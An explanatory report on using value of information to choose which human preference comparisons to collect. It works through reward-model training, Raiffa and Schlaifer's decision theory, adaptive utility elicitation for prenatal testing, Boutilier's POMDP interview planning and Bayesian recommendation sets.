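# Value of information for choosing which human preference comparisons to collect

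## What a preference comparison is worth

A preference comparison is one judgement of which of two outputs is better, such as two chatbot answers, two summaries of the same article or two clips of a simulated robot. The judge is usually a person, though developers now also use AI systems. Developers rely on comparisons for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as tact or a readable style, because people who can't define a good answer can often still pick the better of two.

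Collecting comparisons takes money and attention, so somebody has to choose which ones to collect. Lambert (2026) recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that groups doing open research after the release of ChatGPT could not afford data budgets of roughly $100,000 to $1 million. Since the 1960s, decision theory has had a criterion for choosing what information to collect, called the *value of information* (VOI), which is the expected gain in the value of a decision from seeing an answer before deciding. An answer is worth collecting only if it could change the decision and the expected improvement outweighs the money and attention spent. Since 2000, researchers have used VOI, or a substitute that is easier to compute, to pick questions for patients weighing prenatal tests, for shoppers, for people teaching simulated robots and for annotators of language-model outputs.

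### From choices to scores

A *query* is the question an *annotator* answers, here usually which of two outputs they prefer. Lambert describes the standard training recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, as three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to questions and instructions. They then collect preference comparisons and fit a *reward model* to them, which gives any output a numerical score. Finally, the language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result is a new *policy*, the general term for the rule by which a system acts or answers.

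A reward model also has a simpler use. A developer can generate several answers to one prompt, score them all and hand over the one with the highest score, without changing the language model at all. (Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons directly. They still need comparisons, so the question of which ones to buy remains.)

To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how the choices arise. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each output a hidden positive strength and sets the probability that a judge prefers output i to output j at i's share of their combined strength. If one writes each strength as e raised to the power of an unbounded score r, this becomes a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

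P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(i) − r(j))))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by lowering the average loss. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. In practice, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score as a single number.

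Lambert points out that the formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons can therefore rank a set of outputs without showing whether the best of them is any good. To find that out, a developer needs to compare the outputs against a reference point of known value.

### The decision behind the query

The value of information is defined only relative to a decision. Preference comparisons could inform several different decisions, and the same answer can be worth a great deal for one and nothing for another.

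The smallest decision that a comparison can inform is which output to give. The system has generated several answers to a user's question, and the developer wants to give the user the best one. A comparison helps if it could change which answer ranks first. Choosing which policy to train towards is a much larger decision, since the options are all the ways the system might behave across all the prompts it might receive. A comparison matters to this decision by changing the reward model, which then changes training. A third decision is whether to deploy the trained system or keep the old one. Here, a comparison's result matters only if it could change which option has the higher expected value.

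*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) gives a medical example with the same structure as the deployment decision. A doctor can keep using an old drug with a known cure rate or switch to a new drug with side effects and an unknown cure rate. More testing of the new drug has value to the extent that it might change the doctor's choice.

### The definition and what follows from it

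Raiffa and Schlaifer, both at Harvard Business School, wanted to work out what an experiment was worth before anyone ran it. Their method is to imagine each possible outcome, find the best decision after that outcome, and average the resulting expected values by how likely each outcome is. From this average they subtract the expected value of the best decision available now. Applied to a query q with possible answers y and available decisions d, where U(d) is the value of decision d, the definition reads:

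VOI(q) = Σ P(y) × max E[U(d) | y] − max E[U(d)]

The sum runs over the answers, and each maximum runs over the decisions. In the first term, the maximum is inside the sum because the decision maker chooses after seeing the answer. In the second term, a single decision has to serve for every state of the world, so the query's value comes entirely from being able to wait for the answer before choosing.

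The VOI of a query is never negative if the decision maker updates correctly and is free to ignore the annotator's answer. Let d0 be the decision that looks best now. The decision maker can still take d0 after any answer, so the best decision after that answer has at least as high an expected value as d0 under the updated beliefs. This remains true when we average over all the answers. Under Bayes' rule, the average expected value of d0 after the answer equals its expected value now. The first term of the definition is therefore at least as large as the second.

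The same steps show that the VOI is zero if d0 remains a best choice after every possible answer, because each comparison in the argument is then a tie. The VOI is positive if at least one answer with nonzero probability would make another decision strictly better. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of notes on Bayesian decision theory, includes the corresponding theorem that when an experiment costs nothing and its outcome might change the final decision, it is strictly better to see the outcome before deciding.

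Human annotators cost money, so a comparison that could change the decision may still not be worth collecting. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the expected cost of an experiment from its expected value and call the difference the expected net gain of sampling. This report calls it the *net value* of a query. If a comparison would rarely change the decision, or would often change it but only between two almost equally good options, its VOI can be positive but smaller than the annotator's fee.

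Subtracting cost from value makes sense only if both are measured in the same unit. Money is the obvious choice, but Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest the number of patients cured or the hours spent on research for problems where money plays no part. Choosing a unit is difficult for reward models because there is no agreed price for a slightly better answer. The value also depends on how many people the decision affects. An improvement of 0.05 on some scale of quality is hardly worth a minute of an expert's time if one user sees the answer once, but well worth it if the decision determines how a system answers a million people.

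### Clairvoyance, and a complaint about Shannon

Raiffa and Schlaifer consider an ideal experiment that reveals the true state of the world exactly. Its expected value is an upper bound on the value of any real experiment about the same uncertainty. They also show that this bound equals the expected *regret* of acting now, where regret is the value lost by acting on what one believes instead of on the truth. A real experiment is worth the amount of expected regret it removes. The bound is often easy to calculate, and if it is below the price of a single query, the developer has no reason to buy one.

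Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, illustrated the same idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity for a fee. He compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine in thermodynamics, an unattainable ideal against which engineers measure real machines.

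Claude Shannon's theory of communication, from the 1940s, measures information in bits, and the number of bits in an event depends only on how probable it was. If losing everything in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information. Howard thought this measure useless for decisions because it leaves out what the events would mean for the person concerned. He wrote that attempts to apply Shannon's theory outside communications had largely "come to grief".

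Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The company wins if it bids below its rivals, and then earns its bid minus its cost. With no further information, the best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. If a clairvoyant told the company its own cost before it bid, its expected profit would rise by 1/96, compared with 27/96 if the clairvoyant told it the lowest rival bid.

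In Shannon's terms the two pieces of news are nearly alike. The rival bid has twice the range, so stating it to any given precision takes just one bit more than stating the cost to the same precision. Yet it is worth 27 times as much. Howard explained the gap by what the company can do with each piece. If it knows the rival bid it can decide whether to win the contract, by bidding just below it or staying out. If it knows only its own cost it can avoid a bid that would lose money, but it still cannot tell whether it will win. (Knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the two separate values added together, so pricing questions one at a time can go wrong.)

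In a sequel, Howard examined what clairvoyance turns out to be worth after the event. With probability 19/32, learning its own cost makes no difference to the company's profit, and with probability 7/32 it lowers the profit. The losses occur because the company adjusts its bid to the cost, and sometimes bids lower than it needed to or loses a contract it would have won. The expected value is positive even though these losses occur, so a query with a high VOI can still produce an answer that leaves the developer worse off than having no answer.

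Howard's complaint has an exception that is relevant to reward models. Raiffa and Schlaifer also treat problems in which the decision is itself a numerical estimate, and the decision maker loses more the further the estimate is from the truth. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the VOI of a query is proportional to the expected reduction in variance. Reducing uncertainty is then the goal, and variance ranks the queries correctly, though bits may not. Ranking queries by uncertainty can go wrong when the estimate is only a step towards some other choice.

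### Four outputs and six questions

When the choice is between outputs, the number of bits a preference comparison provides can be very different from its value. For example, suppose a developer has to give a user one of three outputs.

- Output A is worth 0.6 for certain.
- Output B is worth 0.9 with probability 0.4, and otherwise 0.2.
- Output C is worth 0.5 or 0.1, at even odds and independently of B.

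The developer can also show annotators a reference output R, worth 0.3, but cannot give it to the user. Before any query, the expected value of B is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the expected value of C is 0.3. The best decision now is A, with a value of 0.6.

Suppose first that the annotator never makes a mistake, and that the developer can ask "A or B?". With probability 0.4, the annotator picks B. The developer then knows that B is worth 0.9 and gives B. With probability 0.6, the annotator picks A, and the developer gives A, which is worth 0.6. The expected value with the answer is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, so the value of information is 0.72 − 0.6 = 0.12. An answer with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 carries 0.97 bits of Shannon information.

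Suppose the developer instead asks "C or R?" The annotator is equally likely to pick either, so the answer provides one bit of information, the most possible for a question with two answers. A learner that ranked queries by bits would choose this one. The answer reveals whether C is worth 0.5 or 0.1, but A beats C in both cases, so the developer gives A regardless and the VOI is 0.

The full list of pairs, with an annotator who makes no mistakes, looks like this:

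| Query | Bits in the answer | VOI |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| B or R? | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| B or C? | 0.88 | 0 |
| C or R? | 1 | 0 |
| A or C? | 0 | 0 |
| A or R? | 0 | 0 |

"B or R?" is as useful as "A or B?", even though the developer can never give R to anyone. R is worth 0.3, which lies between the two possible values of B, so the comparison reveals which value B has. A useful query therefore doesn't have to compare two options the developer is considering. "B or C?" does compare two such options and provides 0.88 bits of information, but if the annotator picks B, its expected value rises only to 0.6, the same as A's, so the developer gains nothing by switching from A to B.

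Perfect information about everything in the example would also be worth 0.12. C can never win, so the only useful thing to learn is whether B is the good version or the bad one. The expected regret of giving A now is the same, because with probability 0.4 the developer misses out on an extra 0.3. A single error-free answer to "A or B?" therefore reaches the upper bound, and no question after it could add value.

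### When the annotator makes mistakes

Real annotators disagree with each other and with themselves. Suppose the annotator in the example answers "A or B?" correctly 80% of the time. The annotator now picks B with probability 0.44, which is the sum of 0.32 for cases where B is better and 0.12 for mistakes. After that answer, the probability that B is the good version is 0.32/0.44, about 73%, and the expected value of B is about 0.71. The developer switches to B and expects to gain about 0.11. If the annotator picks A, the expected value of B falls to 0.30 and the developer stays with A. The VOI is 0.44 times the gain from switching, or 0.048.

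An error rate of one in five therefore removes 60% of the query's value. If each answer costs 0.05 in the same units, the net value is 0.07 for the error-free annotator and −0.002 for the annotator who is right 80% of the time. Only the error-free annotator is worth hiring at that price, even though either one's answer could change the decision.

For any accuracy p that is high enough to act on, the calculation reduces to one line. Switching to B after the annotator picks it gains 0.3 with probability 0.4p and loses 0.4 with probability 0.6(1 − p), which gives a VOI of 0.36p − 0.24. This reaches zero at an accuracy of two-thirds. Between one half and two-thirds the annotator's choice of B still makes B look better than before, just never better than A, so the developer gives A whatever the annotator picks. The answer continues to carry information throughout that range: about 0.27 bits at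 80% accuracy, 0.08 bits at two-thirds and 0.03 bits at 60%. (Annotators who are wrong more than two-thirds of the time become useful again, if the developer knows it, since their answers can simply be turned round.)

Assuming a fixed accuracy is a simplification. In the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator errs more often when the outputs are close, and the error rate depends on the scale of the scores. If the values in the example are used directly as scores, the good version of B leads A by 0.3, and the annotator picks it only 57% of the time. The bad version trails A by 0.4, and the annotator correctly picks A only 60% of the time. One answer then has a VOI of 0. If the scores are multiplied by ten, so that the same differences in value produce much more consistent choices, the accuracies rise to 95% and 98% and the VOI rises to 0.11. To estimate what a comparison is worth, a developer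 therefore needs to know how reliably annotators can tell the outputs apart, as well as how good the outputs might be.

Overestimating an annotator's accuracy can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the developer believes that the annotator is right 80% of the time when the true figure is 60%. The developer switches to B whenever the annotator picks it, and the average result is 0.36 × 0.6 − 0.24, a loss of 0.024 compared with never asking. The proof that the VOI is never negative does not rule this out, because it averages over the decision maker's own beliefs, which are wrong here. Ordinary reward-model training is more vulnerable to this problem than the ideal Bayesian in the proof, because every comparison in the dataset enters the loss and no step checks whether the policy would be better without it.

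### The price of the calculation

One can work out the VOI of each pair in the example by hand, and Raiffa and Schlaifer explain why such problems are easy. When the value of every decision is linear in the unknown quantity, only the mean of one's beliefs about that quantity affects the decision. Valuing a query then requires only the probabilities of the possible means after the answer, which they named the "preposterous distribution". For "A or B?" answered with 80% accuracy, the mean of B moves to 0.71 with probability 0.44 and to 0.30 with probability 0.56. The VOI is the average amount by which B's new mean exceeds 0.6, counting shortfalls as zero.

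Calculating the value of a comparison is much harder when training a language model. A hundred outputs for a single prompt make 4,950 possible pairs, and each pair has two possible answers, so there are 9,900 possible outcomes to consider. If the decision is which of the hundred outputs to give, each outcome requires updating beliefs and finding the output with the highest mean, which a computer can manage. If the decision is which policy to train, each outcome requires a new reward model and a new round of reinforcement learning, so choosing pairs this way would cost far more than paying the annotator.

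Raiffa and Schlaifer held that a decision maker starts by choosing intuitively which options deserve attention, and should use formal methods only in the parts of the problem where the benefit justifies the effort. A developer of reward models still has to choose which approximation to use. One that takes little computation is to rank pairs by how uncertain the reward model is about them. With the error-free answers above, that ranking puts "C or R?" first.

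## Prenatal testing advice that asks only what can change the recommendation

Early in pregnancy, a woman can have the fetus tested for Down's syndrome by chorionic villus sampling (CVS) or amniocentesis, or have neither test. Both tests can cause a miscarriage. CVS carries the higher risk, but it is more accurate and available earlier. She also has to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. A *strategy* specifies which test to take, if any, and what to do after each result. Doctors can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes from her age, but the best strategy also depends on how she feels about those outcomes, which they have to ask her.

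In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) designed a program that asks the patient as few questions as possible. It picks each question by its value of information for the choice of strategy, so it follows Raiffa and Schlaifer's criterion quite closely.

Clinics had often avoided the problem by assuming that everyone had the same preferences, which led to the advice that all women over 35 should have a test. Women's preferences differ too much for that advice to suit them all. *Preference assessment of prenatal diagnosis for Down syndrome*, a survey of 186 pregnant women, measured preferences as *utilities*, numbers that represent how good an outcome is for a particular person. The mean utility of a miscarriage was 0.76 ± 0.31, a wide spread on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

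Asking each woman about every outcome is not practical either. The model describes an outcome by the type of test, the health of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knew about the fetus, and whether she can have a later pregnancy. These allow 108 combinations. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013; first presented in 2000) reports that interviewers in this field got through about ten outcomes an hour. At that speed the full list would take almost eleven hours. Practitioners also told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions.

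### Comparing an outcome with a lottery

The questions are *standard gambles*, a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. The interviewer offers the woman a choice between some outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst possible outcome otherwise. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0. If she prefers the certain outcome when p is 0.7, its utility to her is above 0.7, and if she prefers the lottery, its utility is below 0.7. Her utility for the certain outcome is the value of p at which she is indifferent between it and the lottery.

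The scale needs endpoints that mean the same to everyone. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) assigns 1 to the birth of a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy and 0 to the death of the pregnant woman.

A standard gamble is a preference comparison in which one option has a known value, because a lottery with probability p is worth exactly p. The lottery serves as a reference, like output R in the example with outputs A, B and C, but the interviewer can set its value anywhere on the scale.

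In a traditional interview, the interviewer repeats the gamble with different values of p until the woman changes her answer, then moves on to the next outcome. This takes many questions per outcome, and the hardest come last, when p is close to her point of indifference. The order in which the interviewer tries the values of p also affects the estimated utility. Chajewska, Koller and Parr did not try to find an exact utility. Their program asks about one gamble, records her yes or no answer, and often moves to a different outcome for the next question.

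### Other patients as a starting point

To work out the VOI of a question, the program needs probabilities for the possible answers. Chajewska and her co-authors treat the patient's utilities as random variables and learn their distribution from earlier patients. Miriam Kuppermann, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, had interviewed 70 women considering prenatal tests about 22 outcomes, and 51 completed the interview.

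Chajewska and Koller fitted these data with a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, in which each component represents a group of women with similar preferences. They found that three groups fit best, but warned that the database was too small to show the true structure of the population. For the experiment with the question-asking program, Chajewska and colleagues used a single Gaussian with no correlations, because they could not reliably learn anything more complex from 51 women.

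The program begins with this distribution as its prior for a new patient. It finds the strategy with the highest expected utility, which requires only the mean of each uncertain utility. It then estimates how much the patient would lose on average by following that strategy instead of the one truly best for her. If the expected loss is below a threshold, the program stops and recommends the strategy. Otherwise it asks her about the gamble with the highest VOI, removes the part of the distribution that her answer rules out, and repeats the calculation.

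Chajewska and Koller also considered choosing the question that would most reduce uncertainty about the patient's utilities, measured by information gain or reduction in variance. This rule could select questions about an outcome that almost never happens. The VOI of those questions is close to zero, because a very unlikely outcome has little effect on which strategy is best.

### The best question lies where two strategies tie

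A gamble can use any p between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible questions about each outcome. The program can ignore nearly all of them because of how expected utility depends on a single unknown.

A strategy's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. If only one outcome's utility is unknown, it appears in only one term of the sum, so the strategy's expected utility is a straight line in that unknown, with a slope equal to that outcome's probability. The best strategy at any value of the unknown is the one whose line is highest. The upper edge of the lines is *piecewise linear*, made of straight pieces joined at corners. At each corner two strategies tie, and the best choice changes from one to the other.

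For example, let m be a woman's utility for a miscarriage caused by the test, and suppose the test causes one 10% of the time (far more often than in reality, to keep the numbers readable). Taking the test has an expected utility of 0.85 + 0.1m, and taking no test has an expected utility of 0.91. The two tie at m = 0.6. If m is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, its mean is 0.5, so the test is worth 0.90 and the program would currently recommend no test. It can now ask whether m is above some value c:

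| Value of c | Probability of yes | Bits in the answer | Value of the test after yes | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.910 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.0075 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.930 | 0.0080 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.935 | 0.0075 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.945 | 0.0035 |

The question at 0.5 divides the possibilities in half and provides the most bits, but the question at 0.6 is worth more. If the program asks at 0.5, a woman whose utility is 0.55 says yes and is advised to take the test, although no test would suit her better. If it asks at 0.7, a woman whose utility is 0.65 says no and misses a test that would suit her better. Asking at 0.6 avoids both mistakes. In this example, the answer is worth as much as knowing m exactly, because the choice depends only on whether m is above or below 0.6, where the two options tie.

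Chajewska and colleagues proved that the question with the highest VOI always lies at a tie between two strategies. Their proof takes a question placed elsewhere and moves it to the tie. This changes the advice only for patients whose utility lies between the old and new positions, and all of them now get the better of the two strategies. If a third strategy is even better after one of the answers, the VOI can only rise.

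The number of ties is also manageable. A strategy matters for a question only if it is best for some value of the unknown utility. The number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the decision tree, but the number that matter never exceeds the number of nodes in the tree. For each outcome, the program has to check at most about twice as many gambles as there are strategies that matter.

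The lines are straight under the assumption that the utilities are independent. But a woman's answer about one outcome involving Down's syndrome probably gives some information about her utility for another. If the joint distribution is Gaussian, the lines stay straight because the expected values of the other utilities shift in proportion to the first. Each answer cuts off part of the distribution, though, so it is no longer Gaussian. The method therefore uses a Gaussian approximation to choose the next question, but the correct distribution to decide whether to stop.

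### Stopping by expected loss

A patient's *utility loss* is how much worse the program's recommendation is than her best strategy, measured by her true utilities. The program doesn't know those utilities, so it estimates the loss by drawing many possible sets of them from its current distribution, finding the best strategy for each set, and averaging the losses.

By Raiffa and Schlaifer's bound, no series of further questions can be worth more than this average, so the program should stop once the average falls below the cost of a single question. If the average is above that cost, asking more may still be a mistake, because the remaining questions might recover only a small part of the loss.

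The program ranks questions by VOI without subtracting the effort of answering them, and uses the threshold to decide when to stop. According to the paper, this effort would be easy to include and would differ between questions. A gamble close to the patient's point of indifference takes more effort, while a second question in a row about the same outcome takes less, because she already has the outcome in mind.

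### Results for 51 recorded patients

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the 51 recorded sets of utilities, using five-fold cross-validation. They divided the women into five groups and tested the program on each group with a prior learned from the other four, so that no woman's own answers contributed to the prior used for her. They repeated the test for different maternal ages, because age changes the medical probabilities, and assumed that the utilities did not depend on age. The ranges in the table cover the different ages.

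| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold (0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Fewest questions | 2 | 3 |
| Most questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility loss | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

These are short interviews for a model with 108 outcomes. Since the prior had no correlations, an answer about one outcome gave the program no information about the others. The interviews must therefore have been short mainly because most of the utilities could not change the decision. The 1998 paper supports this explanation. Using a simplified model of the same problem, Chajewska and colleagues found that only four of 18 possible strategies were best for any of the 55 women whose records they used.

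The useful questions also depended on age. In the 1998 model, the most important question for teenagers was how they would value having a child with Down's syndrome without having been tested, because their risk is so low that only an extreme utility for that outcome would justify a test. For 45-year-olds, the choice was more sensitive to their attitudes to abortion and miscarriage.

The 1998 method also used bits to choose questions. It first grouped women who would lose little by sharing a strategy, then chose questions that reduced the uncertainty about a new patient's group, rather than about her utilities. The 2000 paper reports that the VOI program asked far fewer questions at both thresholds, with a comparable loss at the looser one and a substantially lower loss at the stricter one. The 1998 method also gave no guarantee about the loss from its final recommendation.

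The program's guarantee covers only the expected loss, and some patients did much worse than the average. On the standard gamble's scale, a loss of 0.28 is as bad as exchanging a 28% chance of the best outcome for a 28% chance of the worst. The program usually overestimated the loss, so it was more likely to ask too many questions than too few, but that didn't protect every woman. Wang and Boutilier later chose standard gambles to reduce the largest regret across the patient's possible utilities, instead of the average, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*.

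The program's gambles were also fairly easy. The average distance between p and the woman's point of indifference was 0.41 in the first question, 0.21 in the second and 0.13 in the third, and it was 0.21 over 20 questions. The program sets p where two strategies tie, which for most women is well away from their point of indifference. People make the most mistakes near indifference, so larger distances should mean more reliable answers.

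The experiment could not show whether they do. Its answers came from recorded utilities rather than from patients, and the program treated every answer as correct. The interviews that produced the records were long and tiring, so the "true" utilities contain errors too. The results show that a few accurate answers can lead to nearly the same advice as a full set of utilities. It would take a trial in a clinic to establish whether real patients would answer these gambles accurately.

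### When no single answer is enough

Chajewska and colleagues value each question as if it were the last one before the decision. They acknowledge that this is *myopic*, and that considering every possible series of later questions would be intractable. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, objects that a myopic rule can miss questions that are valuable only in combination. If no single answer can change the decision, every question has a VOI of zero and the rule selects none of them.

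If output A is worth 0.6 and output B is worth 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.2 otherwise, one answer from an annotator who is right 65% of the time has a VOI of 0. A vote for B raises its expected value from 0.48 to 0.587, which is still below 0.6, so A remains the better choice. The annotator would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for one answer to change the choice.

Now suppose the developer asks two annotators whose mistakes are independent. If both pick B, the probability that it is the good version rises to 70% and its expected value to 0.688, so the developer switches. Both pick B with probability 0.2425, which is 0.4 × 0.65² for the cases where B is good plus 0.6 × 0.35² for the cases where it is bad. The joint VOI is

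0.4 × 0.65² × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.35² × 0.4 = 0.0213.

Two answers that are worthless separately are therefore worth about 0.021 together. If the annotators disagree, the developer is back at the original 40% and gives A. The pair's value depends on the annotators making errors independently. If both misjudge B for the same reason, the second answer only repeats the first, and the pair is worth nothing.

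It is also better to ask one annotator at a time. If the first picks A, a second answer can't change the decision, so the developer can stop. If the first picks B, which happens 47% of the time, a second answer has a VOI of 0.045. Suppose each answer costs 0.012. Buying both in advance costs 0.024, for a net value of about −0.003. Buying the second only after the first annotator picks B costs 0.0176 on average, for a net value of about 0.004. A developer following a myopic rule, which counts only the value of the next answer by itself, would reject the first question at any price above zero.

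Boutilier illustrates the objection with seven decisions and seven outcomes. Six of the outcomes form a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes in the ring and dislikes the other four, but the system doesn't know which two. Six of the decisions each lead to one of two neighbouring outcomes at even odds, and the seventh leads to the remaining outcome, a safe one with a utility of about 0.75. If the system knew which pair the user liked, it could choose the decision that leads to that pair and achieve a utility of about 0.95.

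One answer can at best establish that the user likes a particular outcome. Its partner could still be the neighbour on either side, so the best risky decision has an expected utility of only 0.725, and the safe choice remains better. A system following the myopic rule therefore asks nothing and recommends the safe choice. Yet two or three well-chosen questions would identify the pair and raise the utility by about 0.20. This example deducts 0.02 for each question, so the gain is several times the total deduction.

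The prenatal testing program would not behave exactly as Boutilier describes. It stops only when the expected loss is low, and here the expected loss of the safe choice is about 0.20, ten times the stricter threshold used for the patients. The program would keep asking questions, but because every question has a VOI of zero, it would have no basis for choosing among them and might ask about the safe outcome first. Checking the expected loss separately can therefore show that a myopic rule has missed something, but not which question to ask. There was no sign of this problem in the prenatal data, where the actual loss moved towards zero as the program asked more questions.

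### Planning the whole interview

Boutilier treats the interview as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model for acting step by step when the true state of the world is hidden. Here the hidden state is the user's set of utilities, which doesn't change. At each step the system can either ask a question, which carries a penalty and updates its probabilities for the possible utilities, or make a decision, which ends the process. He also allows for wrong answers by giving each type of question an error rate.

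Let P be the system's current beliefs about the utilities, and P_r its beliefs after the answer r. The value of being in position P is the better of deciding now and asking the best question:

V(P) = max { max EU(d, P), max [ −c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, P) × V(P_r) ] }

The first inner maximum is over the decisions d, where EU(d, P) is the expected utility of d under the current beliefs. The second is over the questions q, each with a cost c(q), and the sum is over the possible answers. The discount factor γ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

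V also appears on the right-hand side, so the value of an answer includes the option to ask more questions after it. A myopic rule replaces V(P_r) with the expected utility of the best decision available right after the answer. In the A/B example with γ = 1 and a cost of 0.012, this gives 0.600 after the first annotator picks B, because the developer would still give A. If the developer may ask once more, the value at that point is 0.633. With this higher value, the first question is worth asking, and the developer stops if the first annotator picks A.

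The equation covers both the net value of a question and when to stop asking. The system keeps asking questions as long as asking one is worth more than deciding now, after subtracting the cost of that question and any later ones. This applies the full criterion to a whole interview instead of a single query.

Solving the equation exactly is impossible because the system would need a value for every possible distribution over the utilities. Boutilier approximates the value of each type of question with a quadratic function of the current beliefs and the gamble's p. He trains these functions in advance by picking beliefs and questions at random, recalculating the right-hand side of the equation, and adjusting the functions to fit. During the interview, the system only evaluates the functions and picks the highest value.

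Almost all the computation therefore happens before the user arrives. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main stage of training took 3.3 hours on a 933 MHz computer. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, the 240,000 updates took 0.57 seconds each, or about 38 hours. Choosing a question during the interview took a few hundredths of a second. Boutilier accepted that looking several questions ahead during the interview would also solve the myopia problem, but the user would have to wait for the calculation.

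His experiments tested whether the method could work, using artificial decision problems and no human users. His main measure was the *Bellman error*, the difference between the two sides of the equation when the approximate values are put into it. In the four-outcome problem, the average error was about 2.5%. A low error means the values are consistent with each other, but it doesn't measure how good the final decisions are. For the seven-outcome problem, he showed two sample interviews in which the system found the user's preferred pair after two and three questions. The myopic rule would have asked no questions in either.

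The approximation also caused mistakes. Boutilier reported that the system frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and that in some runs of the seven-outcome problem it kept asking about one outcome when it already had enough information to make the best decision. The Bellman error in that problem was about 0.025, larger than the 0.02 penalty for asking a question, so it could easily make a worthless question look worth asking.

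To keep the interviews moving, he added a rule that allowed a question only if each answer had more than some minimum probability under the system's beliefs. The rule excludes questions whose answers are nearly certain, but it doesn't check whether an answer could change the decision.

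## Product recommendation, where the best pair to offer is the best question

A recommendation service can show two flats to someone who is looking for one and ask which they would rather rent. This is a more natural question for them than a standard gamble, in which they would have to weigh an outcome against a lottery. The answers are ordinary preference comparisons, and the service uses them to decide which flat to recommend at the end.

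With gambles, Chajewska and colleagues only had to check the values of p at which two strategies tie. A comparison has no p to adjust, so the service has to search through the pairs. For 187 flats, finding the best recommendation after each possible answer to every pair takes 34,782 belief updates and about 6.5 million expected-utility calculations. The work grows with the cube of the number of options.

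Viappiani and Boutilier found a way to skip most of this work in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010). They set out the argument at length and tested it in simulations in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020).

### Letting the user choose

Suppose that the service has finished asking questions and simply offers the user two flats to choose from. The offer is as good as whichever flat the user picks. Viappiani and Boutilier call the average value of that pick the *expected utility of selection* (EUS). For a user who never makes a mistake, the EUS of options x and y is

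EUS(x, y) = E[max(u(x), u(y))]

where u is the user's utility function and the average runs over the service's beliefs about it.

The two options with the highest expected utilities are often not the best pair to offer. In one example, half the customers for a laptop care only about speed and the other half only about battery life. Two compromise models have an expected utility of 0.55 each, and two extreme models have 0.525 each. A customer choosing between the compromise models gets a utility of 0.6 on average, while one choosing between the extreme models always gets 1.

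Viappiani and Boutilier proved that with error-free answers, the pair with the highest EUS is also a question with the highest myopic VOI. The service therefore doesn't have to choose between offering something the user will like and learning from the user's answer. The same is true of sets of three or more. The service can calculate one average per pair, without updating its beliefs for each answer or searching the flats again, which reduces the work by a factor equal to the number of options.

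In the earlier example, output A is worth 0.6 for certain, B is worth 0.9 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0.2, and C is worth 0.5 or 0.1 with equal probability.

| Pair | EUS (the annotator's pick is final) | Value if the developer chooses after the answer | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0 |

A and B are the best pair both to offer and to ask about. For B and C, the value of offering the pair differs from the value of asking about it, because a developer who has heard the answer can still give A, while an annotator offered only B and C cannot pick A.

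### Why the two coincide

The first of the proof's two steps shows that asking about a pair is worth at least as much as offering it. After the user picks x, the service can always recommend x, and there may be a better item to recommend.

The second step starts from any pair used as a question. The service would recommend one option after each of the two possible answers, and these two recommendations form a new pair. Asking the original question leaves the user with one member of the new pair, but not always the better one, whereas a user offered the new pair directly takes the better one. The EUS of the new pair is therefore at least as high as the value of asking the original question.

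Suppose some other pair were a better question than the pair with the highest EUS. By the second step, we could turn that other pair into an offer at least as good as the question. This offer would have a higher EUS than the pair with the highest EUS, which is a contradiction.

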